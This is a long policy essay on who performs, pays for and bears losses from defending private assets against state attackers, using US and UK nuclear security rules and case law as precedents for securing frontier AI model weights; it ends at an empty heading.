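# Who Pays for Defense Against State Attackers: Nuclear and Defense-Industry Precedents for Frontier AI

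## Why it matters who pays for defense against states

Private companies own about 85 percent of the critical infrastructure in the United States, according to *The Challenge of Protecting Critical Infrastructure* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some of these assets would interest a foreign government, such as a nuclear power station or a defense contractor's missile drawings. Defending them against a state attacker (a foreign government, or a group working for one, that attacks a firm with government resources) costs far more than keeping out burglars. A payment rule is the legal or contractual arrangement that determines who pays for that defense.

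Suppose a foreign state is certain to steal a company's secret manufacturing process unless the company builds a $2 billion defense. The theft would cost the company's owners $1 billion. It would cost others in the country, such as armed forces that must replace equipment the thief now understands, another $4 billion. Building the defense would leave the country $3 billion better off but the company $1 billion worse off, so the company does not build it. The company will buy protection only if it costs less than its own loss, and it need not be careless or unpatriotic to do so. If the theft is only possible rather than certain, the company will spend even less.

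Two figures for nuclear power in Farmer (2004), *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, show how wide the gap can get. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused private economic losses of more than $2 billion, counting the wrecked reactor, the cleanup and the evacuation. In the early 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research laboratory, modeled a worst case for a reactor near Philadelphia that came to about $200 billion, with more than 75,000 deaths within a year. Sandia assumed a full release of radioactive material, the worst possible weather and no emergency response, so the second figure is an upper limit. Farmer adds that those assumptions are far-fetched for an accident but might fit a deliberate attack better.

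Several other factors reduce the owner's share of the harm. In *Statement of Peter R. Orszag*, testimony to the September 11 commission, Orszag (2003) pointed to bankruptcy. If a modest attack and a catastrophic one would both bankrupt the firm, its owners gain nothing by paying extra to prevent the catastrophe. They may also expect a bailout like the one airlines received in 2001. When the danger is theft, the damage may happen elsewhere. A pathogen stolen from a poorly secured laboratory can be used to attack another city, and the laboratory does not pay for the damage.

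The evidence that firms underspend is weaker than the theoretical case. The few data Farmer found suggested that private companies had increased their security spending relatively little in the three years after September 11. But he allowed that they might already be doing as much as the national interest required, since the cheapest measures, such as intelligence gathering, are often ones that only a government can take. The argument from the owner's loss shows that the owner's spending limit is too low, but not whether a particular missing defense is worth buying or whether the owner should be the one to buy it.

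Left to themselves, owners and governments tend to wait for each other to pay for defense. *Sharing the Watch* (Donahue and Zeckhauser, 2006) describes how owners regard war as the government's concern and expect the public sector to provide most of the protection, while officials conclude that a firm with a valuable asset has enough reason to protect it.

### Performing, paying and losing

Arguments about who should defend a private asset often conflate three questions: who performs the defense, who pays for it, and who bears the loss if it fails. Donahue and Zeckhauser stress that one party can deliver a service while another finances it, and a third party can bear the loss.

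Airport screening in the United States shows all three. Before September 2001 the airlines had to pay for it, and they hired private security firms on low-budget contracts. The work paid so badly that yearly staff turnover at Chicago's O'Hare airport ran above 200 percent. After the attacks Congress moved the work to the federal government, and within about a year more than 60,000 federal employees were doing the screening. The government took on only part of the expense. As Farmer explains, it charged the airlines a fee and covered any shortfall from general revenue. Congress handled losses from the attacks themselves separately, limiting the liability of the airlines whose planes the hijackers had used and giving many of the direct victims financial relief.

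Donahue and Zeckhauser doubt that changing who did the airport screening was what mattered. They think private screeners might have done as well with better funding, constant testing with dummy weapons and heavy fines for lapses, and note that Israel and many European countries used private contractors. On that reading, the old system failed because those paying for screening had a strong incentive to spend little.

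Sorting defenses by performer and payer gives four combinations, all of them in use.

| | Private payer | Government payer |
|---|---|---|
| Private performer | Guards at a commercial reactor | Contract guards at a US Army weapons depot |
| Government performer | Britain's nuclear police, who bill the site operators | Military air defense |

The guards in the top row may do much the same work even though different parties pay them. The Congressional Research Service's *Guarding America* (2005) reported that one contractor, Wackenhut, supplied guards to 30 of the country's nuclear plants, while another, Akal Security, guarded Army bases and weapons depots.

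The bottom left cell is the least familiar to Americans. Britain protects its civil nuclear sites with a specialist armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, whose officers hold public police powers. According to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the force had over 1,800 officers and staff in March 2026 and drew most of its funding from the companies that operate the sites. The UK Defence Journal's *Nuclear police costs rise as stress cases nearly double* put operating spending at £178.7 million for the year, up from £154.1 million. The force also took on four non-nuclear energy sites that year.

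By contrast, the government both provides and pays for air defense. Reactor owners do not fly fighter aircraft, and the Air Force does not charge them for patrols.

A single site usually falls into more than one cell. An American reactor has private guards at the fence and the military above it, and several times after September 11 state governors also put National Guard troops around the perimeter. Much of the practical dispute is about where one performer's job ends and the next one's begins.

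The table does not cover the third question, who pays for losses, which has its own rules. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents, each reactor operator in 2004 had to carry $300 million of commercial insurance and, if needed, contribute up to about $100 million per reactor to a shared pool. With 104 licensed reactors, the total coverage was a little over $10 billion, about a twentieth of Sandia's worst case. The law also caps the industry's liability, so victims would bear any losses above the cap unless Congress voted to compensate them.

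Who bears the loss also affects who is willing to pay for prevention. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 shifted property losses from terrorism above a certain level to the federal government. Donahue and Zeckhauser point out that owners then had little to gain from reducing risks above that level. Economists disagree about how much this reduced owners' prevention efforts in practice.

### Where the bill ends up

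The company that pays for a guard force or a hardened network often does not bear the final cost. That cost can fall on three main groups of people.

The cost of defense stays with shareholders when the company cannot raise its prices, typically because its competitors do not have the same expense. Profits fall, and so does the value of the business. Orszag described how a new security cost lowers the market price of an existing prominent building, so that the loss falls on people who bought before anyone foresaw the threat. Some think that is unfair, while others think it is fairer than having everyone else subsidize the owners of famous skyscrapers.

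Customers bear the cost when the company can put it into the price. Price-regulated electric utilities can do this unusually directly, because a public commission approves their rates. Farmer notes that spending on reliable service is a recognized cost in those rates. Customers also paid the $700 million cost of building the Three Mile Island unit that melted down. If regulators let a utility recover the whole cost of its guards, its shareholders pay nothing for them.

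Taxpayers bear the cost when the government does the work itself or subsidizes the firm. They also bear it when the government is the customer. A contractor cleared for classified work, for example, can charge much of its security spending to its federal contracts. Taxpayers can also pay indirectly. In *Nuclear Power*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Shanks (2025) put the constabulary's charges for 2024/25 at £57.9 million for nuclear energy sites and £80.4 million for waste and decommissioning. The operators formally pay both sums, but the state owns the company that runs Sellafield, the largest waste site, so taxpayers bear part of the second.

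Apart from fairness, who pays affects which defense gets built. Donahue and Zeckhauser imagine a chemical plant with two options, each of which would cut the public's risk from an attack by 90 percent. A triple fence with National Guard patrols would cost $100 million over its lifetime. Reformulating the plant's products, or vetting its staff strictly, would cost $50 million. If the government pays most of the cost of the fence and patrols, but the firm must pay the full cost of the alternative, the firm will argue for the fence, and the country will spend twice what it needed to.

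They also cite a case in which federal port-security money paid for surveillance equipment at a port next to a luxury entertainment complex. Auditors concluded that the equipment served ordinary business needs more than it protected against any realistic terrorist threat. Orszag warned more generally that subsidies encourage unnecessarily expensive security measures, and that some of the money goes to firms that would have bought the protection anyway.

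Making the owner pay avoids that waste but brings back the original problem, because an owner spending its own money wants to spend no more than it stands to lose. A regulator can order the owner to spend more, but an owner that cannot pass the cost on will fight the order harder or may leave the business.

An exemption lifts the duty from the owner without giving it to anyone else. The best-known American example is the enemy-of-the-state rule, a federal regulation (10 CFR 50.13) that excuses reactor applicants from providing measures specifically against attacks by enemies of the United States. Taxpayers pay for the missing protection if the armed forces supply it. Otherwise, nobody funds or builds it. The owner and its customers save money, but the people who live near the plant bear the risk and may not know it.

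### Why AI labs raise the question now

Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable artificial intelligence models, hold an asset of this kind in their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), a report from an American research nonprofit, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since overtaken both. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), with no developer watching or restricting its use. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined five security levels, each as the protection needed against the matching class. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, explains that Level 1 stops amateurs,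 Level 3 deals with crime syndicates or insiders, and Level 5 is for a lab that is a priority target of a state. Security Level 5, or SL5, is thus meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable governments. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the page of a project drafting a standard for SL5, current best practice at frontier labs does not reach that level.

The gap between private and national loss may be wider when a state copies a lab's model weights than when a saboteur wrecks a reactor. The reactor's owner can no longer use it, whereas the lab can keep selling access to its model. The lab does lose some of its lead over competitors, which may be worth a great deal. But if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons work, most of that harm falls on other people.

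People disagree about whether the labs' own incentives are enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides. The labs have money, skilled staff and a strong commercial reason to guard their intellectual property. But they are also racing one another, security slows them down, and a lab has less reason to spend on it if it thinks its rivals are skimping. Mitch and colleagues conclude that market incentives alone may be insufficient, particularly against states, though they concede that there is little precedent to show how a security lapse at an AI company would lead to serious harm to society. The $5 billion in the opening example was a made-up number, and nobody yet has a good estimate for model weights.

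The same researchers compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and defense contractors, to find models for AI. The precedents for dividing the cost are also mainly American, though Britain's nuclear police provide a useful contrast. Even the two American cases closest to the AI problem divide the cost differently. A reactor owner pays for its own guards, but the enemy-of-the-state rule excuses it from measures aimed specifically at foreign enemies. A cleared contractor must protect its classified work against foreign spies, but can pass much of the cost to the government.

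## The 1967 rule that excuses reactor owners from defending against enemy states

The enemy-of-the-state rule came out of a dispute over two reactors near Miami. Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to build them at Turkey Point, an unpopulated site on Biscayne Bay about 25 miles south of the city. The application went to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then licensed civilian reactors. By law, the AEC could not license a reactor that would harm "the common defense and security" or public health and safety.

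Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. He argued that the AEC should consider the danger from 1970 through 2011, when the reactors would be running, not just the state of the world in 1967.

The three-member licensing board was unsure whether it should consider enemy attack. After a conference on February 10, 1967, it let Siegel take part but referred the question to the commissioners. They told the board not to consider the subject, because they had approved a proposed rule on it on February 9. At the hearing Siegel apparently called no witnesses, but he tried to raise enemy attack in cross-examination. The board upheld objections to his questions, approved the permits and stated that it had not considered enemy action.

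Siegel appealed to the commissioners. He also wrote to ask them for a formal public hearing on the proposed rule. They refused the hearing but offered him a meeting with the agency's director of regulation, which he did not take up. On August 4 the AEC rejected his appeal, and on September 19 it adopted the rule, describing it as a statement of what the agency had always done. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2008) attributes the rule to Cold War concerns.

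Siegel then challenged both the permits and the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, where he argued his own case. The court upheld both on August 6, 1968. Judge McGowan found no sign that Congress had wanted the AEC to consider enemy attack. He concluded that Congress had used "common defense and security" to mean such things as guarding nuclear material against loss, leaving enough of it for the military, and keeping it and classified information away from disloyal people. He read the health and safety standard as concerning industrial accidents. An applicant had to show that the plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against the forces of a foreign enemy.

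The court decided only that the AEC had the power to adopt the exemption. McGowan stressed how much discretion Congress had given the agency, and nothing in his opinion would stop the agency from using that discretion to narrow or repeal the rule.

### What the rule covers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), 10 CFR 50.13, is one sentence long. Under it, a company applying to build and run a reactor, or to amend its license, need not provide "design features or other measures" for the "specific purpose" of protection against an attack on the plant by an enemy of the United States or the use of American weapons. The NRC took over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the 1970s.

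"Design features" are built into the plant, such as a thicker concrete dome. "Other measures" has no stated limit and, on an ordinary reading, includes guards, patrol boats and anti-aircraft guns. The AEC's published justification was narrower than the rule. The agency argued that no practicable reactor design could withstand the full range of modern weapons, which has little to do with whether a company can hire more guards.

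The words "specific purpose" make the exemption depend on what a measure is for. The Turkey Point plans included a massive containment structure and rapid shutdown systems, both intended for accidents. The AEC acknowledged that these would also help in an enemy attack, but the exemption does not cover them. Suppose a two-foot wall would stop any criminal gang and a four-foot wall would also stop foreign commandos. The regulator can require the first two feet, but the owner can refuse to build the other two because they would serve only against the enemy. Few measures divide this neatly. A camera or a background check helps against everyone, and the rule contains no method for deciding the purpose of such a measure.

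The exemption covers "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage", so it applies to covert agents inside the plant as well as to bombers. It does not mention theft, so it probably does not cover a spy who copies drawings or carries off uranium without destroying anything. That reading fits the D.C. Circuit's view that protecting nuclear material from loss or diversion is one of the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act. The distinction between theft and destruction matters for AI labs because a state attacker would usually want to copy a lab's model weights, not destroy them.

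An enemy can be "a foreign government or other person", so a group or an individual may qualify. But neither the rule nor the list of Atomic Energy Act terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines "enemy", and some attackers are hard to classify. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* describes three hijackers who in November 1972 forced an airline pilot to circle the atomic facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into the nuclear plant there unless they got what they demanded. If they had chosen a licensed reactor, it would have been unclear whether they were enemies of the United States or ordinary criminals. Guards have even more trouble telling the difference, because they cannot see who sent an attacker and a foreign government has good reason to hide its part.

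The clause about American weapons excuses the owner from protecting the plant against their "use or deployment" in US defense activities. For example, an interceptor missile might miss a bomber and fall on the reactor. If the military defends a plant, the owner does not have to pay for protection against the hazards of that defense.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since extended the exemption to its newer licensing rules. *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007), 10 CFR 52.10, also applies it to early approval of a site and to approval of a standard reactor design. A designer with no site or customer can therefore leave out protections against enemy attack, and a utility that later buys the reactor gets a plant without them.

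In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published another set of licensing rules, which its *Part 53* describes as an alternative framework for commercial plants. Section 53.110 includes a broader version of the exemption. The 1967 rule mentions only applicants, but the commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2026) adds "licensees", so a company already running a reactor under Part 53 is excused even when it is not applying for anything.

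The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) and *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* are larger proposals that would loosen many other requirements. Neither includes the exemption in its summary of major changes.

### The reasons for the exemption

The AEC gave three reasons in its August 1967 order for leaving enemy attack out of licensing. They differ in strength, and none supports the whole exemption.

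The AEC argued that civilian firms can neither accurately predict how an enemy would attack nor design a plant to withstand it. This is hard to dispute for bombers and missiles. Even Lyman (2026), a persistent critic of reactor security, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that there are no practical protective measures against hijacked jets used as missiles. Siegel's point about the years up to 2011 also supports the AEC's argument. A company cannot easily rebuild a containment dome as the threat changes, while the Air Force can move its fighters.

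The argument is much weaker for sabotage. A foreign agent who plants explosives in a pump room is doing what an angry employee might do, and many of the same locks, searches and background checks work against both. An owner that can't stop every attack may still have reason to prepare for some, and the AEC itself thought containment would give some protection. A regulator can also describe the attackers that owners must plan for, so that owners don't have to predict this themselves, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later did in rules such as *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

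The AEC also appealed to tradition, arguing that the country had long relied on the military for defense against foreign enemies, so all citizens shared the burden. History partly supports this. *Preparations for Continental Defense* lists the protection of vital nonmilitary installations as one of four main lines of military preparation before the United States entered the Second World War. But that protection was part of the military's own preparations, whereas in 1967 the AEC assumed that the military would protect civilian sites.

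The AEC's claim that the nation shares the burden is more doubtful. The AEC described enemy attack on a reactor, as on other important industrial sites, as a risk "shared by the nation as a whole". Taxpayers everywhere share the cost of the Air Force, but if bombers broke open a reactor at Turkey Point, the radiation would harm people in Miami far more than people in Seattle. The harm could also spread much farther than from a bombed steelworks. National funding also gives owners no reason to consider how hard a site is to defend. Florida Power & Light chose a site close to Cuba, and neither the company nor its customers had to pay extra for any air defense the site might need.

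The AEC's remaining reason was secrecy, since much of the relevant information was classified and it did not want to discuss the rest in public. That is a good reason to stop Siegel from questioning witnesses about air defenses, because a public transcript of a reactor's weak points would help an attacker. But it does not explain why the owner should have no duty at all, since the AEC could have reviewed the owner's defenses in private. The notes to the court's opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, quote a section of the Act that let the AEC make rules for protecting nuclear secrets that private parties received in their licensed work. Today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a body of rules for licensees that need classified information.

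Judge McGowan also wrote that the AEC had in effect decided that the burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. He had in mind a requirement that an applicant show its plant was protected, for its entire life, against the various attacks foreign enemies might make. Few companies could have shown that, so the prediction is believable. However, he did not estimate the cost or consider a lighter duty that the industry might well have survived, such as protection against a handful of foreign saboteurs.

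Congress had already limited what nuclear companies owed for the public's losses when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to the Department of Energy (2021), it did so because private companies might otherwise have withdrawn from the industry over unresolved questions of liability. But the Act also guaranteed money for victims, and its stated purposes in the U.S. Code include allowing the United States to pay part of the public's losses. The AEC put nothing comparable in place when it excused reactor owners from defending against enemies.

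### No money and no order to defend

The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, does not oblige anyone to defend a reactor. In the notice published with it, the AEC explained that it excused owners because protection against enemy acts was a responsibility of the "defense establishment" and the agencies in charge of internal security. The AEC did not order the armed forces to protect reactors and had no authority to do so. The D.C. Circuit also did not examine whether any air defenses covered Turkey Point.

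The rule does not transfer any money either. Suppose hardening the plant against air attack would have cost $50 million. Under the exemption, the company's shareholders or customers keep that money. The Air Force does not receive it, and Congress does not have to provide a replacement. The AEC could not simply have paid for the work itself, because the U.S. Code's "Subsidies" section, just before *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, generally barred it from spending its own funds on building or operating licensed plants.

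Protection therefore depends on what the military and other agencies decide to provide. Lyman writes that soon after September 11, 2001, two campaigners sent the NRC's chairman a letter urging him to ask the Pentagon for anti-aircraft weapons at nuclear plants. The chairman replied that the agency had taken a number of actions and was reviewing its requirements, which Lyman calls a "non-answer". The NRC never required the owners to defend against air attack either.

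Lyman, who campaigns for stricter rules, also reports that al Qaeda had considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York on September 11. It decided against this partly because it expected the airspace to be protected, an expectation Lyman thinks was wrong. If so, that mistake helped to protect the plant, but owners and neighbors can hardly rely on the next attacker to repeat it. The military can defend the country's airspace without putting missiles at every reactor, but the exemption applies whether or not the military defends that airspace.

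### Who bears the loss if an enemy attack succeeds

Reactor operators fund insurance and a shared pool under the Price-Anderson Act to cover "public liability". 42 U.S.C. 2014(w) defines this as any legal liability arising from a nuclear incident, with a few exceptions, including "claims arising out of an act of war". If foreign bombers broke open a reactor in wartime, neither the insurance nor the pool would pay for the neighbors' losses.

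The definitions do not specify what counts as an act of war or who decides. By contrast, they let the government decide whether an event was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release of radiation beyond the site, and no court can review its finding. After a covert attack, people who had lost their homes might have to wait for compensation while lawyers argued over which government was responsible and whether its act amounted to war.

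Siegel argued from this law that Congress must have wanted the AEC to consider sabotage when it licensed reactors. He cited a congressional committee report that said the Act would cover a single act of sabotage if someone could show that it was not an act of war. The court found this "very slender support", according to Go Syfert's copy of the notes, and saw no link between what the indemnity covered and what the AEC had to examine before granting a license.

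As a result, the owner's duty to defend depends on whether the attacker is an enemy, while compensation depends on whether the attack is an act of war, and an attack can meet one test but not the other.

| Attack | Must the owner prepare for it? | Do Price-Anderson funds pay the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime bombing by a foreign state | No | No |
| Sabotage by a foreign agent that is not an act of war | Not with measures specifically against enemies | Yes, up to the limit |
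| Sabotage by an employee with a grudge | Yes, if the regulator requires it | Yes, up to the limit |

If a foreign saboteur attacks a nuclear plant, reactor operators may have to help pay for the damage, even though the law did not require the plant's owner to prevent the attack.

Victims of an act of war might try to sue the owner for negligence outside the Act. The owner would probably answer that federal rules had excused it from providing the protection they said was missing. Congress could vote to help the victims afterwards, as it did for many victims of September 11, but it would have no obligation to. The owner would lose its reactor, and unless Congress helped, the people living nearby would bear most of the remaining loss.

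## How regulators draw the line between private and government defense

Reactor owners must still be able to stop attackers who fall outside the enemy-of-the-state rule, up to a limit set by the design basis threat (DBT). The DBT is the NRC's description of the attackers that a licensee, a company with an NRC license to run a nuclear facility, must be able to defeat. Licensees do not have to plan a defense against anything stronger, which the NRC calls a beyond-DBT attack.

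### From intelligence reports to mock attacks

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff have reviewed the threat regularly since 1979, together with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. According to the NRC's 2007 notice on the design basis threat (DBT), they consider tactics that possible attackers have used, discussed or trained for, rather than every attack someone could imagine. After September 11, to set the number of attackers, they analyzed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years. The result depended partly on how they counted attacks. An official US report for 2001 described September 11 as four separate but coordinated hijackings, which makes about five men per attack, while the FBI treated the hijackings as a single act of terrorism, which makes nineteen.

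The commissioners then adopt a public rule that describes the attackers in general terms. The current rule, 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment to destroy and may have help from inside the plant. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. They can come by land or water, in one group or several, and may time their assault to coincide with a vehicle bomb. Reactor owners have to stop them from sabotaging the plant. A separate design basis threat for theft applies to certain fuel plants that handle weapons-usable material.

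The public rule contains no numbers. The NRC keeps details such as the attackers' exact weapons in documents that only people with clearance and a need to know can read. These documents count as guidance, so the NRC can revise them after a threat review without a new public rulemaking, provided the change fits the rule's general wording. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking, because the NRC had shown drafts to the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and to New Jersey and Illinois, but not to the public. The NRC answered that anyone could still comment on how many attackers owners should plan for, and that publishing the details would help attackers.

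The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that a licensee must be able to defeat, known as the design basis threat. Each licensee turns this description into plans for its own site, which the NRC reviews and approves. *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* calls the requirement performance-based, meaning that the licensee can choose its own mix of fences, guards and cameras as long as it can defeat the attackers with "high assurance".

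The NRC tests the result with mock attacks at each reactor site at least once every three years. The attacking team tries to reach and "destroy" a target set, a combination of safety equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core. The Congressional Research Service reported 136 of these inspections from the program's start through 2010, typically with three mock attacks each. Ten of the attacks, or about one in forty, destroyed a complete target set. The service later reported one such case in 23 inspections in 2012, though the attackers may only have damaged that target set. According to the NRC, plants must promptly add security when an exercise exposes a weakness.

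Critics doubted that the tests were independent, because Wackenhut, which guarded many of the plants, also managed the mock attackers. The NRC replied that it designs and judges the exercises itself and that no mock attacker takes part at their own plant. But the mock attackers are no stronger than the DBT specifies, so a plant that beats them every time may still lose to a larger force.

### How the owner's duty grew

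Owners were once responsible for much less. *Experience in implementing regulatory requirements to protect against industrial sabotage*, a power industry conference paper, reports that until 1973 the regulator did not expect owners to defend against a determined group of professional saboteurs. For some years after that, the NRC required security without defining the attacker. GAO (1977), a report by Congress's auditors, found that defenses varied from plant to plant as a result and that the guard forces were generally ineffective. The NRC agreed that the plants' security was inadequate.

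The NRC adopted the first DBT in February 1977 "wholly of its own accord", according to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Tougher security at N-plants* (1977) that the DBT required owners' plants to be able to hold off "several" dedicated terrorists with military training and automatic weapons, and that guards could shoot to kill if necessary.

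The NRC took much longer to add truck bombs to the DBT. In the mid-1970s it proposed vehicle barriers but dropped the idea. In 1986 it accepted that a chain-link fence would not stop a vehicle, but thought armed guards would limit what intruders could do next. In 1991 it rejected a petition to add truck bombs, partly because the United States had seen only one such attack, in 1970. It changed its mind after a vehicle intrusion at the Three Mile Island plant and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The NRC's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994) added vehicles and vehicle bombs to the DBT and required owners to install barriers.

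Two industry groups and several utilities objected that a truck bombing was an attack by an enemy of the United States, so the enemy-of-the-state rule excused them from defending against it. The NRC disagreed, reading the rule as excusing owners only from work that belongs to the armed forces. It noted that the 1967 rule came from a dispute over missiles from Cuba, and that a company can put up a vehicle barrier far more easily than it can stop a missile. The agency added that a truck bombing did not need a foreign sponsor, because anyone could get the vehicle, explosives and know-how inside the United States. It also rejected the idea that "para-military" attackers must be enemies, since some paramilitary groups are entirely domestic.

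The NRC's example only partly fits this reasoning. In its notice, the NRC stressed that the World Trade Center bombers had ties to Middle East extremists. But the bombers had organized the attack in the United States with materials from the open market, and the NRC was concerned with what that showed other people could do.

After September 11 the NRC raised the DBT by order, without a public rulemaking. Its orders of April 29, 2003 required larger guard forces, more patrols and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the plant, and stricter screening of workers. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the DBT by rule and to consider 12 factors, including large teams of attackers, suicide attacks and threats from the air.

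The March 2007 rule codified requirements similar to those in the earlier orders, so the NRC expected no additional burden on existing plants. The rule added waterborne bombs and cyberattacks to the public text. It also removed some words that had limited the threat. The phrase "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons was shortened to "including", and the new text no longer described the inside helper as one individual.

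### What private guards can defeat

The industry used the enemy-of-the-state rule again in 2007. It argued that the DBT already described the strongest attackers a private force could reasonably face, so requiring more would make owners responsible for defending against enemies of the United States. This time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered with a general test. The DBT covers attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend", regardless of their identity, sponsor or nationality.

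An owner's duty depends on who is attacking under the 1967 rule, but on how strong the attackers are under the 2007 test, and a regulator can describe an attack of a given strength in advance and simulate it in drills.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its limit on what private guards must defend against partly on the weapons they can legally have. Guards generally have only the weapons available to civilians, and the agency thought it unreasonable to require owners to defeat attackers whom only military weapons could stop. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) explains that the Energy Policy Act of 2005 let the agency authorize machine guns and semi-automatic assault weapons for certain licensees. In the NRC's view, better-equipped guards could justify a stronger design basis threat in future without conflicting with the 1967 rule.

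The NRC also stated that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are not equivalent. An attack can fall into one category, both or neither.

| | Attacker is not an enemy of the United States | Attacker is an enemy of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Within the DBT | Domestic extremists with rifles and a truck bomb | A small team sent by a foreign government with the same weapons |
| Beyond the DBT | A domestic criminal gang with far more gunmen than the DBT includes | A missile strike by a foreign military |

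An owner must be prepared for both attacks in the top row. The enemy-of-the-state rule does little to relieve the owner of defending against the foreign team, since the owner needs the same guards and barriers to stop domestic extremists.

The owner need not plan to defeat the criminal gang, and the gang is not the foreign military threat that the AEC left to the armed forces in 1967. The police and the FBI would presumably respond, but neither the DBT rule nor the enemy-of-the-state rule requires them to prepare.

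Part 53, the 2026 framework for new plants, still measures a reactor's physical protection against threats "up to and including" the DBT, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Airliners and *Public Citizen v. NRC*

The NRC left air attacks out of the 2007 DBT, although about 820 of the 919 public comments had asked it to consider "beamhenges" or similar barriers. A beamhenge is a shield of steel beams and cables that stands some distance from a reactor and is meant to protect it from an airliner. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, had petitioned for beamhenges in 2004.

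The agency argued that actively stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, and that a private company would also have to identify the plane as hostile and get permission to fire within a very short time. It relied instead on other agencies to prevent an attack through measures such as reinforced cockpit doors, passenger screening and air patrols. It had also ordered owners to prepare for large fires and explosions, and considered that sufficient without the shields.

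The State of New York and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged the decision in the federal appeals court for the western states. They lost in July 2009, though one of the three judges dissented in part. The court could overturn the decision only if the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, so the majority did not have to decide whether leaving out aircraft was wise.

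Judge Hall, for the majority, found that the reasonable-expectation test was consistent with how the NRC had set the DBT since 1977. She compared a hijacked airliner to a missile. Guards can fight attackers who arrive in a truck, but attackers in a plane die in the crash, and private guards cannot have the anti-aircraft weapons needed to shoot the plane down first. The law requires "adequate protection", which allows some risk. The majority thought the NRC could reasonably count on other agencies and on the fire measures to provide that protection.

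The majority was less convincing about barriers. It held that once the NRC had excluded aircraft from the DBT, it did not have to consider passive defenses such as beamhenges, which are steel shields, in that rulemaking. But the NRC excluded aircraft because guards could not fight them, and that reason does not apply to a shield that works without guards.

Judge Thomas accepted the reasonable-expectation test but dissented on aircraft. He pointed out that the NRC had required barriers against truck bombs in 1994 and had not explained why it would not even consider barriers against airliners. The majority answered that the NRC had adopted the 1994 requirement as a matter of prudence, beyond what adequate protection required, so it was not obliged to do the same for aircraft.

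Thomas also listed studies, including some the NRC had commissioned, that suggested some plants might not withstand an airliner crash. One, by Argonne National Laboratory, warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown". The NRC cited its own newer studies, which found a release of radiation unlikely. It had not offered them to the judges even for private review, and it never addressed the studies that contradicted them. The secrecy may have been justified, but it left the court with little way to check the agency's main factual claim.

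In footnote 8, the Ninth Circuit majority limited *Siegel*, the 1968 decision on the enemy-of-the-state rule. It wrote that the regulator's very broad discretion to ignore enemy attack and sabotage would not apply today, because the NRC had since set design basis threats under the adequate-protection standard and Congress had told it which threats to consider. The footnote does not strike down 10 CFR 50.13, and the outcome of the case did not depend on it. But if the NRC tried to stop considering sabotage altogether, it could no longer count on *Siegel* as a defense in that court.

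Six weeks before the ruling, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had itself required passive defenses against airliners, though only for new reactors. Its aircraft-impact rule of June 2009 requires applicants to analyze a crash by a large commercial aircraft and build in features that limit its effects. They must show that, with less reliance on operator action, either the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and either the spent fuel stays cooled or its pool stays intact. The draft rule required this only "to the extent practicable", and the NRC removed those words. Existing reactors do not need the new features, but their owners must have procedures for coping with large fires and explosions from any cause.

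The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats stopping an aircraft attack on a nuclear plant and surviving the impact as separate jobs. Government agencies are responsible for stopping the plane, and private companies bear part of the cost of surviving the impact. Companies bear this cost even though the attack is beyond the design basis threat, which is the threat a plant must be able to defend against.

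The NRC's explanation also brought back the question of who is attacking. The NRC left aircraft out of the DBT because private guards cannot stop them and because such an attack is "in the nature of" one by an enemy of the United States. The second reason would be hard to apply if an American pilot with a grudge crashed an airliner into a reactor. The rule also requires design features against something the NRC likens to an enemy attack, although 10 CFR 50.13 excuses applicants from providing features specifically to protect against enemy attacks. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the rule as requiring designers to plan for the impact, whoever is flying the plane.

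### Guard capacity, cost and the real threat

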